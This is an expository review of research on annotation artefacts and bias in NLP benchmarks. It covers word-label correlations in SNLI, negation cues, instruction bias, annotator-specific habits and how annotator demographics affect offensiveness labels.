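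Very common words can pass the test with only a slight skew toward one label. A word that occurs 10,000 times passes if about 36% of its uses have the same label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

Gardner and colleagues checked whether models pick up on such words. They took an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SNLI and gave it a single word as the premise or hypothesis, leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 words with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's average probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points. This shows the model's bias when it sees only one word. The bias may be much smaller when the model has two full sentences, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge.

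Gardner and colleagues' test can't distinguish a writer's habit from a rule of grammar. They also applied it to sentences like "We ate spaghetti with forks", where "with forks" describes the eating, and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. The features were pairs of a verb and a preposition. The pair "have" and "of" was a strong clue that the phrase describes the noun, as "of tea" describes the cup in "have a cup of tea". They admit in a footnote that this isn't an artefact, since English hardly allows anything else. By their definition it would be one, so they needed their knowledge of English to make the exception.

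### What perfect balance would cost

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, start from the same premise, that context can reverse the meaning of any word. They point out that it applies to phrases too, and give a tiny training set as an example:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

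Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model could label all four phrases correctly either by learning what the words mean or by memorising the phrases. If it memorises them, it will label "not very good" as praise because it contains "very good", and it will have to guess the label for "good" alone.

Balancing pairs of words as well as single words may remove everything there is to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example of the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. Neither digit predicts the result by itself, so a model has to learn from the pair. If every pair appeared equally often with each label, the model couldn't learn the function. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would remove all the information about the labels from any dataset.

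Nobody balances data that far. The four phrases above are balanced for single words and still contain all the information needed to learn the rule. The argument therefore proves that balancing can't remove every shortcut without also removing the task, but it doesn't prove that balancing single words does harm. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves say that this kind of balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise.

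Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection is that some correlations are worth learning. Speakers leave out most of the context and rely on listeners to fill it in. When the paper was written, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. In a conversation about 2019, it was Donald Trump, and in one about the first season of *The West Wing*, it was Josiah Bartlet. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift. If a dataset showed pleased and disappointed recipients equally often, a model trained only on that dataset wouldn't learn which reaction is more likely.

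They consider the reply that a dataset could balance the name "Biden" overall while keeping the link between Biden and 2022, and answer that people often don't mention the year. A stronger reply, and I think the natural one from Gardner and colleagues' position, is that a balanced test wouldn't erase what a model had learned elsewhere. The objection is mainly about training data, and it has less force for models that learn about gifts and presidents from general text before they see a benchmark.

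Schwartz and Stanovsky don't want models to guess every time. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. It answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence, but they would have preferred it to abstain or ask. They also think models should not fall back on social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, even when the links are common in text.

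### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares Gardner and colleagues' rule with a causal one called counterfactual invariance, which a word passes if changing it alone never changes the label. Eisenstein shows that a word can pass either rule and fail the other, using imaginary restaurant reviews made up of a dish, a verb and a description, such as "The pizza was delicious".

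Suppose that reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. A number α sets how strong the tendency is:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If 80% of pizza reviews in a dataset are favourable, the word "pizza" helps predict the label. But the label doesn't depend on the dish, since "The sushi was delicious" is just as favourable as "The pizza was delicious". A model that relied on "pizza" would do badly on reviews from a town with different tastes. Eisenstein regards this correlation as the kind of artefact worth removing.

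Suppose that reviewers use "is delicious", "isn't disappointing", "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious" equally often. Half of the reviews with "isn't" are favourable, and so are half of those with "delicious". Neither word predicts the label on its own, so the data satisfy Gardner and colleagues' rule. But the label isn't invariant to either word, because changing one of them reverses the meaning of the review.

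Real reviewers use negation much less than half the time. If they used it in only 10% of favourable and 10% of unfavourable sentences, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" would be favourable. The word would then break Gardner and colleagues' rule, even though the reviewers had only written ordinary English. Every word is uninformative only if α is exactly zero and negation appears in exactly half of each kind of review. A more realistic grammar would add conditions, so Eisenstein expects almost no natural dataset to meet them all.

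Eisenstein concludes that a word must be informative to be spurious in the causal sense, but that being informative is not enough. A z-test can list candidate words, but someone who knows the task has to decide which of them matter. Both "delicious" and "isn't" can be informative, and changing either can change the label, so neither rule explains why a model may rely on "delicious" but shouldn't rely on "isn't".

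### Cues that readers need

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that negation needs separate treatment. They describe a word's effect on a label with two probabilities:

- **Necessity:** in an example that has the word and the label, the chance that the label would change if another suitable word replaced it.
- **Sufficiency:** in an example that has neither, the chance that adding the word would produce the label.

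A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" scores low on sufficiency but high on necessity. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" in the premise and "will not grow" in the hypothesis. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so even a perfect reader has to use the word. A model goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence. They therefore reject both rules for words like this, since the label should depend on them.

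Over-reliance on a word like "not" is harder to test than over-reliance on a director's name. To find out whether a model relies on the name, one can change it and see whether the answer changes. Removing "not" doesn't work as a test, because the answer should change anyway. One has to keep the word and change the text around it, which can introduce new difficulties.

Joshi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with another clue, the overlap in words between premise and hypothesis. RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, was right on 93.6% of the high-overlap examples in MultiNLI that weren't entailments. It was right on only 56.2% of similar examples from HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on overlap. But HANS also tests constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of RoBERTa's errors may come from unfamiliarity with these constructions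 and not from reliance on overlap.

Whether a negation is needed to determine the right answer also depends on the example. "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts "The woman was happy" with or without "not". Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, checked by hand how often removing a negation would change the right answer in several benchmarks. In QNLI, where a model decides whether a passage answers a question, removing the negation would make no difference in 97.7% of cases. The figure was 63% for the film reviews in SST-2 and 45.1% for CommonsenseQA. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes a similar finding from 2020, that removing a negation in SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE often leaves the label unchanged.

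RoBERTa did worse when the negation mattered, with an F1 score on SST-2 of 0.86, compared with 0.95 when the negation was unimportant. On QNLI the scores were 0.67 and 0.92, but the 0.67 is based on only about 20 examples. A benchmark can therefore misrepresent negation by making it too good a clue to the label, as SNLI does, or by including too few examples where understanding it matters.

### Other people, another way

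The most practical test is whether a pattern would hold if other people posed the same task in another way. A pattern that would hold is a valid cue, part of the language or the world, while one that would disappear is an annotation artefact. This test should work because, according to Eisenstein, the frequencies of words and topics vary a lot between sources, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. For example, people in one town may like sushi more than people in another, but both will use "delicious" as praise.

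To tell whether a pattern is a flaw in the data or part of the language, it's important to change both the writers and the procedure. Proebsting and Poliak changed only the writers, from crowdworkers to language models. This exposed "swimming" as a tendency of GPT-4, which used the word 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions, though it isn't among the main clues in the human text. But "sleeping" remained a clue to contradiction. Contradictions contained 91% of its uses in GPT-4's hypotheses and 82% in Llama 2's, so the pattern could still come from the procedure.

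The hypotheses in the MPE dataset also come from photo captions, but its makers simplified existing captions and asked people only to label them. Poliak and colleagues' list of the dataset's strongest clues to contradiction includes no negations or words about sleep, and none of the listed words appears with the contradiction label more than 67% of the time. The dataset is small, so this is only modest evidence that the negation and sleep clues in SNLI came largely from asking people to write contradictions.

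The evidence on negation is mixed. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written more naturally. It cites Poliak et al. and Gururangan et al., but neither paper measured this in ordinary text. Negation was also a strong clue to contradiction in SICK, whose sentences were generated by rules. Some of the correlation is probably valid and some an artefact, but nobody in this debate has measured how much is which.

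Asking whether a pattern would hold in text by other people also requires specifying which people. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify the data to which a pattern should generalise, and no pattern holds in all conceivable data. "Amazing" would still indicate a positive review from almost any other group of film-goers, but perhaps not in a collection of sarcastic reviews.

Even a valid cue can make a test too easy, which worried Gardner and colleagues. A model that treats every "amazing" as praise would do well on most collections of film reviews. Testing whether it understands the reviews requires many that describe a film as "far from amazing".

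## How do instructions and individual writers shape crowdsourced text?

People write differently depending on the task. Measuring this requires texts that the same people wrote for different purposes. The Story Cloze Test, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning from 2016, contains such texts. Each question gives the first four sentences of a story and two endings, and a model has to choose the ending that makes sense. In one story, John likes a girl at work and acts silly to get her attention. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him more. In the right ending, she finds this charming and gives him a second chance. In the wrong one, John is happy that she has rejected him.

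### Right and wrong endings

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first wrote five-sentence stories on subjects of their choice. Other workers then read the first four sentences of some of these stories and wrote two new endings for each, one right and one wrong. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and sound sensible out of context. Since the same person wrote both, a model couldn't choose between them by recognising the writer. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, nine simple methods all did about as well as guessing.

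In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a simple classifier to label single story endings as right or wrong without the rest of the story. The classifier used the ending's length, four-character sequences, and sequences of up to five words in which labels such as "noun" or "adjective" replaced the content words. They also compared the new endings with the original ones, which workers had written as part of a complete story.

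| Endings to tell apart | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong | 64.5% |
| Original and right | 68.5% |
| Original and wrong | 75.6% |

Wrong endings were more likely to begin with a name and end with a noun, and contained more negative words, such as "hates". Right endings had more pronouns and adjectives, and used "and" more often. Original endings were the longest, averaging 11 words compared with 8.75 for right endings and 8.47 for wrong ones, and had more exclamation marks. The difference between right and wrong endings must come from what the writers were asked to do, because the same people wrote both. Differences from the original endings could also come from the writers themselves, because different workers wrote those.

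The benchmark itself is easier than labelling single endings, because it always offers one of each kind. On these pairs the classifier scored 72.4%, only 2.3 points below the best published system of the time. Most of the rise from 64.5% is what one would expect from seeing both endings. Suppose that the classifier's scores for right and wrong endings follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. Then

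accuracy on single endings = Φ(d/2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its centre. An accuracy of 64.5% on single endings gives d ≈ 0.74, which predicts about 70% on pairs. The makers' precaution of using one writer per pair may even have helped the classifier a little, because comparing two endings by one person cancels out that person's usual style.

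Schwartz and colleagues also trained a neural language model on the complete stories and had it choose the ending with the higher value of

P(ending | story) / P(ending)

The division corrects for endings that are likely regardless of the story. This model, which used the story, scored 67.7%, lower than the system that didn't. Combining the two gave 75.2%, a record at the time, while people scored 100%.

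Schwartz and colleagues call these clues stylistic, but a four-character sequence can also be a word like "hate", which is closer to content. Either kind of clue lets a model answer without the story. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that writing a wrong ending puts people in a different state of mind, since earlier studies found that liars also use fewer pronouns and more negative words, but say this needs further investigation. Writers may also choose an unpleasant turn because it is an easy way to spoil a cheerful story.

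More specific instructions might reduce the difference. In COPA, a commonsense benchmark from 2011, a model must choose which of two sentences goes with a premise. For example, "I put my plate in the sink" goes with "I finished eating", not "I skipped dinner". COPA's makers asked the writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang, and the classifier scored only 53.2% on it. However, COPA has just 1,000 examples, and its sentences are so short that they leave little room for style.

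### Examples in the instructions

Besides "animals" and "outdoors", other parts of the example about two dogs in the SNLI instructions have counterparts in the finished corpus. The entailed sentence leaves out the number of dogs, and workers often replaced exact numbers with vaguer words. In the neutral sentence, some puppies run "to catch a stick", and added purposes became typical of neutral hypotheses. In the contradiction, the pets sit on a couch. Proebsting and Poliak found the word "couch" 477 times in a third of SNLI, and 81% of those uses were in contradictions.

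Gururangan and colleagues think that the example "likely primed" the workers. But workers may have written similar sentences without it, since a more general word is an obvious way to write an entailment and sitting on a couch is an obvious alternative to doing something outdoors. MultiNLI provides a partial check, because Williams and colleagues wrote different examples for each genre. In MultiNLI, "animal" and "outdoors" are no longer among the five strongest clues to entailment, but vague words such as "some" still are. "Because" is still associated with neutral, and negation with contradiction. This suggests that workers took particular words from the example or the photo captions, while their general strategies came from the task. MultiNLI changed both the examples and the source texts, so it can't separate their effects.

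In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in 14 benchmarks, most of which test question answering. They call it instruction bias, meaning that patterns in the examples shown to annotators reappear in what the annotators write. They read each benchmark's instructions to find the most common repeated pattern of at least two words, counting close variants as one pattern, and then searched the benchmark for it.

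| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Instruction examples | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | "What is the (full, first, last…) name" | 36.4% | 57% | 60% |
| DROP | "How many" with field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns | 70% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| MC-TACO, durations | "How long" | 100% | none | 87.6% |
| QASC | "What is", "What does" and similar | 57.1% | 49.3% | 47% |
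| ROPES | "Which is", "Which does" and similar | 42.9% | 74.1% | 20.7% |

On average, the dominant pattern covered 72.7% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the collected items. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a phrase refers to, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instruction examples. The instruction percentages are based on few examples. The pattern appeared in four of Quoref's 11, for instance, and in seven of DROP's ten.

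The averages are also somewhat high because they count MC-TACO five times, once for each kind of question about time, and each kind has only two or three instruction examples. If MC-TACO is counted once, the pattern covers about 65% of the instruction examples and 56% of the test items.

A pattern found in both the instruction examples and the crowdsourced items may not have spread from one to the other. "What is" is an ordinary way to start a question, and "how many" is hard to avoid in DROP, which tests arithmetic on facts from a passage. Parmar and colleagues reply that similar benchmarks have different patterns, each matching its own instructions. For example, many questions in HotpotQA begin with "In which", while "What is" is common in QASC, which also requires combining several facts. But the match is loose. Across the 13 benchmarks with training items, the correlation between the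 pattern's share of the instruction examples and its share of the training items is about 0.5, which could be chance with so few benchmarks. In ROPES, the pattern is more than three times as common in the training items as in the test items, so something other than the instructions must matter there.

To test the effect directly, Parmar and colleagues had ten NLP graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with or without examples in the instructions. The students wrote five questions each time.

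| Task | Pattern | Share without examples | Share with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, durations | "How long" | 38% | 68% |
| Quoref | "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

The students also used fewer kinds of question when they had examples, four instead of ten for MC-TACO and five instead of nine for Quoref. This is the best evidence that the examples caused the patterns, though the experiment was small and graduate students may not behave like crowdworkers. It also shows that the examples only partly explain the patterns. Even without examples, more than a third of the duration questions began with "How long", because that is how people ask about durations in English. With examples, the students used Quoref's pattern only about half as often as the original workers had.

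### Would it help to show no examples?

A controlled experiment suggests that the examples shown to workers affect how varied their wording is. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to reword questions about university courses. They changed one feature of the task at a time and collected 200 rewordings under each condition. They measured variety with PINC, a score that rises with the share of word sequences in the new sentence that don't appear in the original.

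| Examples in the instructions | Variety (PINC) | Rewordings with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two that change both words and sentence structure | 68 | 74% |
| One that changes words, one that changes structure | 58 | 89% |
| Two that change only words | 55 | 90% |
| None | 63 | 84% |

Workers imitated how much the examples changed the original text, so cautious examples produced cautious rewordings. Showing no examples produced slightly less variety than showing the two most adventurous ones, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. More varied text also had more mistakes, which may explain why benchmark makers often prefer simple examples.

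The sentence that workers start from has a similar effect. When Jiang and colleagues gave each worker a rewording by an earlier worker instead of the original question, PINC rose to 74 and the share of rewordings with the right meaning fell to 68%. With sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, PINC was only 38, perhaps because workers kept large parts of the long sentences unchanged.

### Does instruction bias raise scores?

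Unlike the giveaway words in SNLI, the phrase "What is the name" doesn't reveal the answer. At most, a model can infer from it that the answer is a name. Instruction bias therefore isn't an annotation artefact by itself, but it makes the benchmark a narrower sample of the task, so a high score may reflect skill at one type of question.

Parmar and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models either on all of a benchmark's training items or only on those with the dominant pattern. They then scored the models separately on test items with and without the pattern. For DROP they used NumNet+, which has special components for arithmetic. For the other benchmarks they used base and large versions of two language models, T5 and BART, and the table shows the T5 results. The scores are F1, which measures overlap with the right answer.

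| Benchmark and model | Trained on pattern items: with / without pattern | Trained on all items: with / without pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, NumNet+ | 75.7 / 31.8 | 76.0 / 78.9 |
| Quoref, T5-base | 85.9 / 66.0 | 86.7 / 73.1 |
| Quoref, T5-large | 92.1 / 81.1 | 92.1 / 81.1 |
| Average of six benchmarks, T5-base | 52.6 / 44.0 | 53.2 / 48.0 |
| Average of six benchmarks, T5-large | 54.5 / 50.0 | 54.8 / 53.4 |

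The large fall to 31.8 on DROP is unsurprising, because a model trained only on "how many" questions has seen only numbers as answers and would fail on questions that ask for a name or a phrase. With ordinary training, the model did slightly better on the items without the pattern.

Only the results after ordinary training bear on published scores, and these show mostly modest gaps. T5-base scored 5.2 points higher on average when the pattern was present, while T5-large, which is more than three times its size, scored only 1.4 points higher. Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to instruction bias. Their results for BART support this less well, since after ordinary training both the base and large versions scored about five points higher on items with the pattern. Questions without the pattern may also just be harder, in which case some of these gaps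 would remain even for a model that had never seen the pattern.

### A few people write most of the questions

Instructions affect every writer, but each writer also has personal habits, which matter more when a few people write most of a benchmark. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three benchmarks with records of who wrote each item: MultiNLI; OpenBookQA, whose multiple-choice questions each start from a scientific fact; and CommonsenseQA, whose questions link everyday concepts.

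| | MultiNLI (matched) | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share by the five most productive writers | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without the writer's ID | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the writer's ID | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Change in accuracy on five new writers | −4.6 to +2.5 points | −23.3 to −12.4 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points |

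One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. If that person tended, for example, to make the right answer longer than the distractors, a model could learn to choose longer answers and gain points on about a quarter of the test. Geva and colleagues use the term "annotator bias" for patterns tied to particular annotators that a model can learn instead of the task.

In one study, researchers added a code identifying the writer to each item and trained BERT with and without it. The code contains no information about the question, so it shouldn't help a model that relies only on the task. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gain on MultiNLI was smaller but very unlikely to be due to chance, because the dataset has so many items. The gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. The test probably understates the effect of writers' habits, because a model that can already recognise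 a writer from the text doesn't need the code.

BERT could often identify who wrote an item. Geva and colleagues trained it to choose between the five most productive writers and "other". They scored it by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of a person's items and rarely attributes someone else's to that person. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top writers of CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the most productive writer of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for those of MultiNLI. A writer with a small share of the data is harder to identify, which may account for part of MultiNLI's lower scores.

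### New writers or harder questions?

Random splits put the same people's work in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues therefore made new splits in which the test items came only from writers absent from the training set. They held out groups of five people who had each written few items, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by between 12 and 23 points. The largest loss is uncertain, because that group had written only about 44 questions. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others.

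They also held out the five most productive writers one at a time, and the results varied widely. For OpenBookQA, accuracy was 13.5 points lower than on a random split for one writer and 8.2 points higher for another. One reason is that some people write harder questions than others. If a model does badly on a new writer, it may have relied on other writers' habits, or the new writer's questions may be harder.

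Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out writer's items into the training set and removed the same number of other items. If the questions were simply hard, a few more examples from the same writer should make little difference, but if the model had too few examples of the writer's habits, its accuracy should rise quickly. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five writers.

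This is strong evidence that the model was learning something specific to each writer, which could include favourite topics as well as phrasing. The gains also occurred for writers on whom the model had done better than on a random split, so a score that holds up on a new writer doesn't prove that the model doesn't rely on writers' habits. However, Geva and colleagues ran this test only on the most productive writers, while the losses of up to 23 points came from groups of less productive writers and may partly reflect harder questions.

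### Why MultiNLI came out differently

On MultiNLI, adding the held-out writer's items to the training data made almost no difference, so the changes in accuracy there seem to reflect how hard each person's items were. Geva and colleagues suggest that adding the items had little effect because no small group of writers dominates MultiNLI, as happens in the other two benchmarks, and because its training set is so large that a model learns from many people's habits at once.

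Another reason may be that MultiNLI's writers share the habits that most help a model predict labels. If hundreds of people write contradictions by adding "never" or "nothing", a model will find the same clue in text by writers who weren't in its training data. This would explain why MultiNLI is so easy to label from the hypothesis alone even though its writers are hard to tell apart. Testing on new writers could then show whether a model relies on personal habits, but not whether it relies on common ones.

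Personal habits also affect MultiNLI. The writer's code raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the model was already right 82.9% of the time without it, so there were fewer errors to remove. The code eliminated about 9% of the errors on MultiNLI, the same proportion as on OpenBookQA.

### Stereotypes that writers add

Workers who have to make something up also draw on their assumptions about people. Rudinger and colleagues distinguish stereotypes already in SNLI's photo captions from those workers introduced when they wrote hypotheses. The workers never saw the photos, so whatever a hypothesis adds to its caption came from the worker.

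Some of the gender patterns appear under every label, but they look strongest under neutral. In entailed hypotheses, "smile" is associated with premises about women, and "workers" and "computers" with premises about men. Age makes little difference, as the words associated with girls include "cheerleaders" and "ballerinas", and those for boys include "fighting" and "league".

A list of words associated with a group can make the evidence of stereotyping look stronger than it is. Pointwise mutual information favours rare words, so Rudinger and colleagues also tested whether each association could be due to chance. In neutral hypotheses, the association between "engineers" and men was statistically significant, but the one between "supervisors" and men was not. The rest of the caption may also explain an association. If captions about men describe building sites more often than captions about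 women do, a crowdworker can write "workers" about men without relying on a stereotype.

In 2025, Proebsting and Poliak repeated the analysis on a third of SNLI, leaving out hypothesis words that also occur in the caption. Makeup, dresses and yoga still tended to appear in the same hypothesis as "woman", and wrestling, suits and poker in the same hypothesis as "man". This method excludes words copied directly from the caption, but a worker could still have inferred the activity from it.

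The patterns for race and nationality were less clear, partly because of how workers wrote contradictions. If a caption mentioned someone's race, workers often replaced it with another. The words most associated with one group were therefore often the names of other groups, which can push stereotypes off the list of most associated words. Some individual sentences were still clearly stereotyped. For a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, one worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as the sentence that might be true. Rudinger and colleagues list possible causes, including anonymity, the workers' backgrounds and a wish to contradict the caption outrageously, but call these explanations speculative.

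### Pay, speed and chatbots

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount per item, so they have a reason to write quickly. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that this led SNLI's workers to adopt simple strategies, such as deleting words from the caption. Bowman and colleagues had also noticed that hypotheses tended to be about as short as they could be while staying clear. Both observations are consistent with workers hurrying, but neither team compared fast writers with slow ones. Hurry can't be the only cause of artefacts, because language models given nearly the same instructions produce even stronger ones, even though they aren't paid per item.

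The rewording experiment provides some evidence on pay. Workers earned 5 cents per sentence, which Jiang and colleagues estimated came to around the minimum wage. One group could earn a 5-cent bonus for each sentence that matched another worker's, a second group could earn it for each sentence that nobody else had written, and a third had no bonus.

| Bonus | Variety (PINC) | Rewordings with the right meaning |
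|---|---|---|
| For matching another worker | 68 | 74% |
| For being different | 69 | 72% |
| None | 66 | 78% |

Each of these differences could be due to chance, so a bonus that could double the pay for a sentence had no clear effect, whereas changing the examples did. However, the experiment would have missed small effects, and the workers learned whether they had earned the bonus only after everyone had finished. Jiang and colleagues didn't vary the basic rate because Mason and Watts had found in 2010 that higher pay doesn't improve the quality of workers' output. The workers wrote rewordings, which have no labels, so the experiment can't show whether better pay would reduce the clues that give away an answer.

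Quick writing need not be repetitive. The workers who reworded other people's rewordings had the highest PINC score and a median time of 25 seconds, compared with 36 seconds under the standard conditions. They had different sentences to work from, so this doesn't settle how speed affects variety.

Workers can now save more time by having a chatbot write for them. Proebsting and Poliak cite a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on one summarisation task had probably used a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey on collecting data from people, warns that such text tends to be less diverse and that undisclosed use makes crowdsourced data harder to interpret. Some researchers have responded by forbidding language models in their instructions, adding technical obstacles or using annotators from their own institutions. Undisclosed use would also complicate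 tests like those of Geva and colleagues, because two workers with different IDs may be submitting text from the same model.

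## How does an annotator's background change the labels?

Annotators also judge text that other people wrote. They decide whether a comment is offensive, an email is polite or an action is acceptable, and they often disagree. Most datasets nevertheless give each item one "gold" label, the answer researchers count as correct when they score a model. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority to choose the gold label, while 27 used extra annotators to settle disagreements and eight used meetings.

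### How a vote hides the voters

Suppose that 70% of the people in group A find a certain post offensive, but only 20% of those in group B do. The makers of a dataset draw five annotators at random from a pool in which a share s belongs to group A. The chance that any one annotator calls the post offensive is

p = 0.7s + 0.2(1 − s)

and the chance that at least three of the five do is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

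| Share of the pool in group A | One annotator says "offensive" | The gold label is "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 76% |
| 50% | 45% | 41% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% |

The post is the same in every row. Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes the label more stable but doesn't make the pool more representative. With a thousand votes, the post would almost always be labelled "offensive" in the first pool and almost never in the other two. In the evenly mixed pool, 45% of people would disagree with the gold label, and the label would not record their disagreement.

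### Dialect and offensiveness

African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had labelled. They used software that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in AAE. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.)

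They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets not labelled "offensive", the classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in AAE, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of White users. For "abusive" in the larger collection, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%.

Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of the others. Yet it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets. Since it made mistakes on only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, at most 12% of them (5.7/46.3) can have been non-offensive. At least 88% were therefore labelled offensive, and a classifier that called every AAE tweet offensive would have scored nearly as well on them.

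That share is partly a result of how the tweets were chosen. The makers of the smaller collection searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, which would find many AAE tweets containing words that are insults from outsiders but not among AAE speakers. So Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on 56 million other tweets. It gave those in AAE an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for those in White-aligned English. To interpret this as bias, one has to assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, and they state this assumption. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a similar study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

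Sap and colleagues gathered more direct evidence in an experiment that collected new labels for 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

| Information given | Offensive to you? | Could offend anyone? |
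|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same, so some of the "offensive" labels must depend on what annotators know or assume about the speaker. It's less clear that the extra information made the labels more accurate, because about 75% of the workers were White and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

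### Race or beliefs?

If White annotators misread AAE, hiring more Black annotators might correct the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether annotators' race or their beliefs affected their ratings more. In the study, 641 Americans answered questionnaires about their beliefs and rated 15 posts: five expressing prejudice against Black people, five in AAE and five containing swearwords.

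Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was strong, at −0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation between participants. Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 on average and White participants at 3.59, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Black and White participants didn't reliably differ in their ratings of the AAE posts. According to the paper's abstract, people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, but the evidence is weak. Among the 641 participants, racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with ratings of racism, accounting for less than 1% of the variation, and no significant link with ratings of offensiveness. In another study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and the link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings of AAE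 fell just short of significance. Political conservatism had a clearer link with ratings of both racism and offensiveness in that study.

Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore barely change the labels on AAE posts, at least if everyone sees the posts without context. But the five AAE posts in the larger study were mild and contained no swearing. Black and White annotators might disagree more about posts with reclaimed slurs.

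### Offensiveness, politeness and reading

Annotators can be expected to disagree about hate speech. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) covers a wider range of tasks with POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. The samples of annotators matched the US population in sex, age and race. Participants rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails, rewrote emails to be more polite, and answered reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD 2.0. The table shows average differences between groups on three of these tasks, after adjusting for the item and the annotators' other characteristics.

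| Comparison | Offensiveness (1 to 5) | Politeness (1 to 5) | Reading (F1, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black compared with White | +0.29 | +0.13 | −0.03 |
| Graduate degree compared with high school | +0.05 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 |

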